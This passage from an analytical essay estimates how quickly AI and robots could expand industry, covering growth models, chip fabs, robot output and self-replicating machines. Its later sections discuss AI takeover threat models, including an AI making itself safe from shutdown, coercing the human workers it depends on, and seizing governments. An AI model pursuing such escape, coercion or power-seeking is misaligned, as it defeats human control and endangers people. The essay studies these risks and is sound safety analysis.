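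Binder then lets production methods change, using only techniques that exist or have existed. A firm without human workers needs no offices, and its vehicles need no cabs. Cheap equipment that wears out quickly also makes sense when output doubles in a year, because a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work after the economy has grown many times larger. Some older methods look better too. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage once robots make labour cheap.

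With these changes, Binder's central estimate for the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper part of the range is speculative. For example, the limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements, as Binder acknowledges. He also finds that lags matter more as growth speeds up, which is the blunting effect from the simple equation.

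### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates above apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Compared with that mix, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Machinery is about 1 per cent of US output, but it would be 17 per cent in that mix.

Binder models the transition with tables that group the economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides each sector's output and investment, and no sector can produce more than its installed capacity allows. People keep consuming as much as they do now. Binder follows electricity most closely, because every industry uses it and power stations need a lot of capital.

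Electricity output first doubles in 2.4 years without lags, and in about four years with an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years. The second doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs. The planner saves at most a few months by scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment, since most of them still serve consumers.

The lag has a much larger effect here than in steady growth. With an average lag of one year, the first doubling takes 5.6 years, more than three years longer than with no lag. This is probably because the delays follow one another. The economy has to build machine-tool factories before it can build many turbine factories, and turbine factories before many power stations. Binder finds that the time to the first doubling rises roughly in a straight line with the average lag. If that line continued to an average lag of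 two years, the first doubling would take almost nine years.

A first doubling in four years would be fast but not unprecedented. China roughly doubled its electricity generation between 2002 and 2007 with human workers. The second doubling, in two years, would be unprecedented on that scale and depends much more on the robots.

The model starts when AI and robots can already do all the work, and it does not estimate when that will happen. Binder notes that investors might hesitate at first and that early automated construction might be slower, both of which would add time. But the economy will probably already be partly automated by the starting point, which would save time.

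### The Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States reaches a very different figure for the effect of an AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry expects its capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14 per cent a year. He estimates that such an AI would raise this to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent a year over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots were also available. After three years, capacity would be 59 to 65 per cent larger than today, compared with 48 per cent without the AI.

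His reasons are the delays described in earlier sections, which he is fairly confident about. But he doesn't derive his estimate of the increase in growth from them, and he describes the estimate as ultimately a guess based on experience and reading.

Much of the gap between the engineer's figure and Binder's comes from the periods they cover. At VerWey's American average of 918 days, a fab begun on the day the AI arrived would start production after two and a half years, so almost all the capacity added in the engineer's period would come from fabs already under construction. Binder also expects a slow start. A first doubling of electricity in four years means average growth of 19 per cent a year, barely above the engineer's range for chips, and growth would start below that average and end above it. The match is partly a coincidence, because electricity and chips are different industries,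 but it suggests that the two could both be right about the first three years and still disagree about the tenth.

They also assume different things about AI and robots. The engineer starts with AI that does desk work, then adds robots that replace technicians and construction workers, who he thinks are not the main constraint. Binder assumes that AI and robots automate every industry at once, including the mines, foundries and machine shops that supply the toolmakers. A larger toolmaking industry can produce more lithography machines, which extra technicians in a fab cannot do.

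Finally, the engineer adjusts a forecast of what chipmakers will do under ordinary commercial conditions, while Binder calculates what an economy could do if it put nearly everything into growth. The engineer's measure also leaves out the higher yields he expects AI to bring to existing fabs. Industry capacity figures normally count wafers, so with higher yields the supply of working chips would grow faster than capacity.

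He says he would change his mind if, for example, a toolmaker used AI to increase its output of EUV machines to more than 200 a year within two years. This is a useful test because it directly measures whether a supplier at the end of a long chain can expand quickly.

### Whether leading-edge chips could hold everything back

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series objected that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because it might be hard to double their production every year with current technology. The commenter still thought a fairly fast explosion was likely. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a sector with long delays can compensate by building more capacity.

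For an economy that is already growing steadily, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose leading-edge chip plants make up 1 per cent of all capital and have a four-year lag, and the economy doubles every year. It must have 15 times as much chip capacity under construction as in operation. That is enormous for the chip industry, but it adds only about 15 per cent to the economy's total capital.

The reply works less well for the transition. Nobody could begin building 15 times today's chip capacity next year, because the toolmakers could not equip it. An input that makes up a small share of total cost can also still limit growth. If every robot needs a certain chip and nothing can replace it, the number of robots can grow no faster than the supply of that chip.

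Broad sectors can hide this problem. In Binder's transition, machinery output doubles within months, because today's output is small and the planner puts other resources into it. But the 71-sector tables group EUV machines with tractors and pumps, and ASML's sales of EUV machines took about three years to double even when demand was strong. The machinery sector's total output could double quickly while its scarcest product hardly grew. Binder also leaves out order queues, which matter most at the start of a build-up. He conceded in his reply that he had not studied chips in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

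In his comparison of fine and coarse tables, the coarser tables give slower growth for the United States, 0.54 a year instead of 0.61, so grouping industries together does not always make growth look faster. But the comparison concerns how much capital each industry needs, and doesn't test whether one irreplaceable supplier could expand in time.

The amount of computing needed to replace a worker may matter more than the number of fabs. At Binder's figure of 130 workers per server, replacing about 160 million American workers would take some 1.2 million servers, with about ten million AI chips. Nvidia alone sells several million AI processors a year, and its newest ones are much faster than those in Binder's calculation. If his figure is right, existing fabs could probably supply enough chips for the early years, and a shortage would appear only after the economy had doubled several times.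 If replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, about 100 million of the chips Binder assumed would be needed, and the shortage would come much sooner.

Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Binder bases his figure on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. In his reply, he accepted that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expected this effect to pass quickly as AI became cheaper to run.

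He also writes in his essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In his own results, though, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year when robot bodies are ten times as expensive and each worker needs ten times as much computing. The doubling time rises from about ten months to eighteen, which is still very fast. For chips, the calculation tests only a higher cost and assumes that the economy can buy as many as it wants.

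### Tasks that people still have to do

All of these results depend on full automation. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Binder largely accepts the distinction. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

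He argues that if automation were nearly complete, with people still needed for one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. Output could then grow twenty-fold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, by which time AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks as well.

The argument is sound if the freed workers can do the job. Moving people into simple assembly or inspection might take weeks. If the remaining task were polishing EUV mirrors or tracing faults in a new fab, the economy would at first have only the few thousand people who already know how to do it. Output that depended on them could grow only as fast as they trained others, even if millions of people were looking for work.

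## Routes that need no new factories

The growth models in the previous section assume that an economy expands by building more factories. An AI system might also get more output from existing factories, convert them to make new products, or use methods that don't need today's kind of factory. Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages, the first of which needs no new factories.

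In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots do the physical work and build more robots, and their number doubles about once a year. In the third, very small machines copy themselves, and their number doubles in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and published it to get feedback.

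They reach the yearly doubling in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, who produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years, and better management by AI might make that two to four times faster. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer. It does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robots' earnings would also have to cover new factories, which raises the payback time to between one and two years. Using cheap AI labour for the desk jobs cuts it to about one year. In their appendix, they conclude more cautiously that the first doublings would take "a few years" in the real world, which is close to Binder's result for the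 transition.

They expect later doublings to be faster because robots get cheaper to make with experience. They estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and a billionfold increase takes about six years. Half of that time goes on the first three doublings, when the robots still depend on ordinary factories, so early delays largely determine the date of the billionfold increase even if the later speeds are right.

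### More output from existing plants

The tenfold gain in the first stage comes from multiplying three factors. AI could watch workers through phone cameras and advise them as they work, which might double their output by bringing average workers up to the level of the best. Better planning could bring average firms up to the level of the best-run ones, which are about three times as productive. Office workers displaced by AI could double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

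David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume workers' ability is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times better than average, the first factor should be larger than two. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution, even when they measure output objectively.

A more serious problem is that the multiplication treats labour as the only limit on output. A fab's machines already run around the clock, so a second technician at each one would add little. As a rough rule, doubling labour without adding equipment raises a typical economy's output by about half. The first and third factors quadruple effective labour, which by that rule multiplies output by about 2.3. With the threefold gain from better management, the total increase is about sevenfold.

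Electricity supply also limits how much can be made without new factories. American power stations generate roughly 40 per cent of what they would if they all ran at full power all year, and some of the unused capacity belongs to wind and solar farms that can't run on demand. Making ten times as many goods would therefore require new power stations, unless AI greatly reduced the electricity needed to make each item.

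Getting more out of existing plants requires no new financing, construction or tool delivery, and usually no new permits. Each process still has the same cycle time, and any change still has to be tested. This approach also depends on workers who are willing to take instructions from a machine all day. For chips, the gain is probably limited to higher yields and fewer idle tools. AI direction might help more in construction, where good instructions could make up for some of the experience that American crews lack.

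### Converting car plants

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot makers to start by taking over existing factories. The usual precedent is the Second World War. Every American carmaker switched its workforce and plants to military production, according to The Henry Ford museum's page *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*.

The most famous result was Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan, although Ford converted its workers and methods there rather than an existing building. Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, recalls in an account on Strategos' *willow run* that he wanted a new plant designed around the assembly line. Ford dedicated the plant in June 1941 and had it ready to train workers about six months later, according to *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* on the hobby site Airplanes Online.

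The plant made its first part that December, and its first bomber flew on 15 May 1942, Business Insider reports. But it completed only 56 aircraft in all of 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Sorensen had promised one an hour. Ford came close to that in March 1944, and in April its crews finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Getting the plant ready therefore took about six months, and reaching the planned rate took another 27.

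Much of the delay came from a lack of knowledge. Ford had designed the line for a product that stayed the same, as a car does for a year or more, but the government kept changing the bomber, so Ford had to keep changing its tools. Ford did not solve the problem by adding workers. Employment peaked at about 42,500 in June 1943 and had fallen to 28,400 a year later, just after the best months of production, partly because Ford had moved work to subcontractors.

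Willow Run supports the sceptics' view that ramps take a long time, but its output grew quickly once the line worked. Monthly production rose twelvefold between January 1943 and April 1944, doubling about every four months.

General Motors did convert car plants. In early 1942 it set up a division to build Grumman's naval aircraft in five of its East Coast factories, and the first fighter flew that August. General Motors was copying aircraft Grumman already made, while Ford was working out a new way to build a bomber. Like a new fab, a converted plant probably reaches volume sooner when its owner copies an existing process.

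Tesla is converting part of its car factory in Fremont, California, to make humanoid robots. It stopped making two car models there in the spring of 2026 and cleared their line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. By October it was making what it calls its first production-quality Optimus robots and had installed most of the equipment needed to make a million a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Musk's production dates have often slipped, but if he is right, the conversion will take at least a year and a half, with two-thirds of that time spent increasing production.

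Tesla still has to debug about 10,000 parts and production details for its Optimus robot, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). The company has not solved the design of the hands, and it depends on rare-earth magnets from China. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published how many robots the line has made.

Converting an existing factory avoids site work and a new building, and usually much of the wait for permits and a grid connection. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, while refitting a car plant takes six to ten months. In China a new factory can take as little as six to nine months, so conversion saves little time there. The owner of a converted plant still has to wait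 for tools and parts and then debug the line. A car plant is no help in making advanced chips, because it has no cleanroom and its machines are far too imprecise.

### How many robots the world could make

Forecasts of humanoid robot production differ by a factor of 2,000, mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about demand and who runs the factories.

| Forecast | Assumption | Humanoid robots per year |
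|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | The market develops normally | 500,000 in 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027, with people in charge | 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable", 5–10 million plausible |
| Todd | Carmakers convert their plants | About 1 billion, perhaps in under five years |
| A commenter on Todd's essay | Superintelligent AI directs everything | About 1 billion within roughly a year |

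The first forecast is from a market research firm and was reported in An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The last is a self-described wild guess from the LessWrong discussion of *how quickly could robots scale up*.

Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million a year of one common type, and each robot needs six. That caps output at 500,000 robots a year, even if robot makers buy the entire supply. Reducers don't need cleanrooms or nanometre precision, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10 to 30 times. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, so AI could make it faster.

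In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses weight to estimate how many robots car factories could make. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each. If they converted half of that capacity to 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He points out that without car plants, output that started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually would take 17 years to reach a billion. He guesses that with superintelligent AI, production could expand two to ten times faster than it ever has.

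Estimating robot output from floor space gives a much lower figure than estimating it from weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At that rate, all the world's car plants would make about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. But the estimate relies on the production target of one small American factory, which makes far fewer robots today. Tesla used to list the capacity of its old Fremont line as 100,000 cars a year, so its plan for a million robots a year implies ten robots for every car, close to Todd's ratio. The Fremont ramp-up will be the first real test of which estimate is right.

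Parts are a bigger obstacle to a billion robots than floor space. At 2.3 kilowatt-hours each, the size Tesla announced for an early Optimus, a billion robots would need batteries equal to slightly more than one year of the world's current production. The suggestion Todd passes on in the LessWrong discussion, that the batteries would take ten times the world's present lithium output, therefore looks too high. The robots would also need 6 billion of the common reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. A different design could use fewer, but no car plant makes them in close to that number.

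Production of humanoid robots in 2026 has stayed close to the fast trend. Denain and Rivière estimate that output was about 16,000 in 2025 and doubling every six months, which would mean 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000. In the summer, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

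Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of the year, they range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Manufacturers also disagree about whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid.

Few of these robots do the kind of work the second stage requires. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that a third of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment and 27 per cent to research and data collection. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800 robots. In the third quarter, factories and warehouses were still only testing them. The growth in shipments is therefore good evidence that companies can expand robot production quickly from a small base, but it is almost no evidence that the robots could help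 build the next factory.

Governments can slow this route too. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots and their components on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô. China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so an American build-up would first have to replace many Chinese suppliers.

### Biological and molecular manufacturing

The third stage depends least on factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, and they point to how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, and a fruit fly population can double in days. They give the fly more weight because it has a brain and reacts to its surroundings, which shows that something fairly complex can copy itself that fast. They concede that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an industrial economy.

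They also try to derive the same speeds by extrapolating from robots. If the number of robots grew a billionfold, and each increase made them cheaper, the doubling time could fall from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how steeply costs fell. The last result is absurd, which suggests that cost trends from ordinary industry can't be used to predict growth on that scale.

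This kind of technology would avoid almost every delay described so far, including the queue for lithography machines. Learning rounds might take days instead of months. It would still need energy and raw materials, but the main constraint would be the time it takes to invent it.

A self-copying system that doubles every three days would grow from one gram to a million tonnes in 40 doublings, or 120 days. If AI systems needed five years to develop it, growth would take up only 6 per cent of the total time. The fruit fly is evidence about how fast such a system could grow, but it doesn't help estimate how long development would take.

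Epoch AI makes this objection in its July 2026 essay. It accepts that the fly proves physical things can double very fast, but considers it weak evidence about AI because people who disagree can choose another comparison. It could think of only one public estimate of how hard a particular technology would be for AI to build, which was Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could double within weeks. Solar power is a much more familiar technology than molecular manufacturing.

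Calculation can show that a technology is possible before anyone builds it. In response to the objection that nobody can make such estimates for technologies that don't exist, Epoch AI cites the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. The first rocket got there 41 years later, a date he could not have predicted from his equation. AI might have shortened that gap considerably, but engineers would still have had to build and test engines.

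Existing biotechnology also gives reason for caution. Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine began with bacteria that can double in less than an hour, but a batch took months because the company then had to process, test and bottle the product. A system that made finished goods directly might skip many of those steps, but it would be much harder to design than a bacterium that copies a piece of DNA.

Others say that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to model, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, more capable systems could too. If they could not, a smarter system might still find a method they had missed, but a fast timeline would then depend on AI being well beyond the best human experts, not just on having many systems at their level.

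## Whether an AI takeover would need its own industry

Until AI systems can do without ordinary factories, they depend on the people who run power stations, make chips and repair machines. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, would lose that support if it killed everyone. Sceptics infer that slow factory growth protects people, because such an AI would have to keep them alive until it had an industry that could run without them. This dependence makes early extinction less likely, but an AI might still take control of the people it needed.

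### The argument from dependence

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Power stations need staff and spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and the engineers who make new ones learn much of the work from one another, so an AI couldn't look it up.

However, the AI systems would have some years to restart chip production, though they would need electricity and repairs from the first day. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted six years on average, 19 per cent of the existing chips would still work after ten years and about 4 per cent after twenty. Better software might let the surviving chips run more copies of the AI. The long ramp-up of a chip factory therefore doesn't by itself determine how long an AI would need people.

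AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI could work out the missing skills for itself, but points out that its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people could notice. It is much easier to see that an AI is making chips than to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that didn't would have less reason to seek power, though AI Impacts notes that people sometimes kill others and themselves. An AI could also overestimate its abilities. A commenter thought the post exaggerated the obstacles by not considering ways around them, but agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time.

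Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to carry on without people.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines that ability as a milestone people can forecast. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. Her test is whether they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid and replace worn-out chips. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations.

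The milestone depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run every power station would not meet it if people still ran them. Cotra expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. A couple of years would be very fast if the industry needed new fabs. It is more plausible if AI systems and robots take over existing plants, because the supply of capable robots would then matter more than construction.

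In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation for any industry. At adequacy, machines can produce at least a little without people. At parity, losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. A self-sufficient AI population needs somewhat more than adequacy. If automated fabs made one chip for every ten that wore out, they would be adequate by her definition, but the AI population would still shrink.

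### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does.

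Cotra has a good record on shorter-term forecasts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, says she came third out of 413 people in a contest to predict AI developments. Lee relies on his experience of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have them. He also points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining 1 per cent would take.

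They disagree first about robot bodies. Lee says no robot hand comes close to a human one, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. The moderator, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they lack sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see worse than human eyes.

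Cotra suspects that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

Lee's other objection to robot bodies is that they wear out. A human body can work for decades and heals after small injuries, while a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has failed. How much this matters depends on the cost of the repair. The $100,000 robot in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate does about $4,600 of work a week. A weekly repair costing $500 would use up about a ninth of that, but one costing $5,000 would exceed it, and a workforce of such robots could not sustain itself. Lee thinks that even with a good prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce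 100 million to a billion robots that were cheap to run and easy to repair.

### Tacit knowledge and the incentive to automate fabs

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run the factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

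Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. The evidence on yield learning partly supports Lee, since knowledge of a process is partly specific to the site and even experts need many rounds of production. But his thought experiment removes the experts overnight, whereas an AI system that had worked beside them for years would start with their records and much of their experience. Chipmakers guard this information closely, so the AI system that learned it might belong to TSMC rather than an AI developer.

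Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate a fab. The owner would save wages, but the machines might not run much faster, and Lee assumes that most routine tasks in fabs are already automated. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and American plants have trouble finding trained workers. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the scarce input is expertise that nobody has written down. If he is right, robots that can carry boxes and tighten bolts won't help much, and the two disputes both depend on how AI could acquire that expertise.

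Collier pointed out that a self-sufficient AI would also have to automate thousands of less profitable suppliers, where nobody has much reason to train a specialised system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee expects companies to keep using cheap specialised machines, with people to load and repair them.

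Cotra adds that AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

### People working under AI direction

Both accept that a weaker milestone would come earlier, in which AI makes the decisions and people do some of the physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this will be possible in theory at least a decade before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse.

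Cotra and Lee both think that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but they disagree about how many an AI takeover would require. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he isn't sure whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. For example, a mine in Chile would need someone on site.

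Suppose the present number is 30 million, and machines take over most of the work while output stays the same.

| Share of the work done by machines | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire people for the rest. Machines would have to do about 99.99 per cent for the economy to need only Cotra's few thousand people, and self-driving cars suggest that the last 1 per cent can take a very long time. The number of people needed also depends on the scale of the economy. If output grew a hundredfold, 99 per cent automation would still leave work for 30 million people. An AI that accepted a smaller population could manage with fewer.

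Cotra cares about this number because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing or whom it could coerce. AI Impacts likewise argues that it would be much harder to win over everyone in a worldwide supply chain.

### Control without self-sufficiency

The answer therefore differs for extinction and loss of control. An AI with long-term goals would need to be self-sufficient, or have a reliable way to become so in time, before it killed everyone, but not before it took control of governments, large companies or armed forces. Cotra writes that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while they still needed people for important physical tasks.

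Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. During the occupation of 1940–44, Germany took a large share of what French workers and managers produced. Most of them kept working because they needed to earn a living, and no single worker could end the occupation by staying home.

Lee makes a related point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The physicists who made the atomic bomb possible did not end up running the country, he writes, because political leaders controlled the resources. He concludes that an AI could not take power through intelligence alone. But the example also shows that a leader doesn't need to be able to do the work he directs, since Truman could not have enriched uranium himself. An AI that controlled the institutions that direct factories would not need robots to replace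 all the factory workers.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would not have to be much smarter than people to defeat humanity. He assumes that they can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer, and that they cooperate against humanity. He leaves why they might do so to other essays.

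His starting point is that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might reach billions.

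None of this requires a new factory at first, because the computers already exist. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could act on Earth only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about both.

Karnofsky's argument is weaker about the physical world. The copies do desk work, which doesn't set the pace of building a fab or a power station. People could also switch off their servers. Karnofsky thinks this would make things harder for the AI systems, but that so many of them would probably find a way to become safe from shutdown and then build up enough resources, including military equipment, to prevail. The delays described in earlier sections would affect that buildup, but they would matter less if people had already put AI in charge of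 existing factories, robots and weapons, which he expects companies and governments to do.

Understanding AI makes the sceptic's case that an AI that turned against people would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that even a brilliant plan would need slow trials in the real world. People could also ask other AI systems for help. Lee expects rival developers to catch up with any new system within months, so the leading AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best one.

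Karnofsky had already argued that a balance between many AI systems would not help if they cooperated against people. His disagreement with Lee therefore depends largely on whether the other systems would stay loyal. Lee thinks developers will be able to give copies of a system different goals, as they can now. If he is right, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would not all be on the same side. Slow factories do not help settle the question, because loyal and disloyal systems would both depend on them.

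### How much bargaining power people would have

An AI that needed people would have some reason to treat them well. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have given people freedom and property because the states needed their people, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

How badly people could fare depends on what each side would have if they failed to agree. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the relationship between people and AI as a bargain. It finds that people can end up worse off than their baseline, even when the AI depends on them completely, if the AI has strong bargaining power and no concern for them.

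For example, suppose people would produce 40 units a year without AI, and people and AI together produce 100. But breaking with the AI now would lead to a conflict that left people with only 10, so they will accept anything above 10. The two sides divide whatever remains after each has received what it could get alone.

| What the AI could produce alone | AI's share of the remainder | What people get |
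|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55 |
| 0 | 90% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 30 |
| 50 | 90% | 14 |

In the second row, the AI can produce nothing without people, but people still get less than half of what they would have had without the AI. In the third, the AI has built enough industry to produce 50 units alone, and people get less than 40 units even though they bargain with the AI as equals. Even partial self-sufficiency therefore helps the AI, because every factory that runs without people improves its bargaining position.

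The example treats people as a single group that can threaten to stop work. In practice, workers in different countries would have to agree to stop at the same time, and the AI could offer some of them a better deal.

How long an AI would depend on human workers also matters. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines when people could avoid catastrophe under a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. It first assumes that people can credibly punish the AI, then removes their advantages one by one. The bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that expected to need human workers for 50 years would have a much larger stake in their health and skills than one that expected to replace them in five. A slow factory ramp-up would therefore probably help people even after a takeover, though it would not guarantee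 their freedom.

### Whether people would build the industry themselves

An AI's dependence on human workers protects people only until someone builds an industry that can run without them, and the AI may not have to build it by force or in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects great pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, because the first country to have one would gain huge economic and military advantages. Untrained workers might do some of the early construction by following instructions from AI on their phones.

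A misaligned AI that still depended on human industry could cooperate and wait, though it would have less reason to if it expected its developer to replace it with a newer system. If it did wait, people would pay for the factories, approve the permits and solve many of the ramp-up problems for it. At Cotra's stage of supremacy in AI production, every country would rely on an automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then take over easily. She thinks having its own industry would be enough for an AI to take over, but might not be necessary.

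People could also die long after losing control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats later industrial expansion as a separate cause of death from the takeover itself. Slow factory growth would delay deaths from that expansion but might not give people more time to prevent the takeover. Suppose AI systems gained control in year 3 and finished building an independent industry in year 20. For those 17 years, they would still need human workers. The workers might win back some control by collectively refusing to work, but that would be much harder than keeping control in the first place.

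## How much warning each side's view implies

Keeping control would be much easier than winning it back, so it matters how early people could see a takeover coming. Warning time is the time between the first sign people could recognise and the last point at which they could prevent the takeover. If the first sign is an automated industry, in which AI systems and robots do the work, warning time depends mainly on how fast that industry grows.

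### From doubling time to warning time

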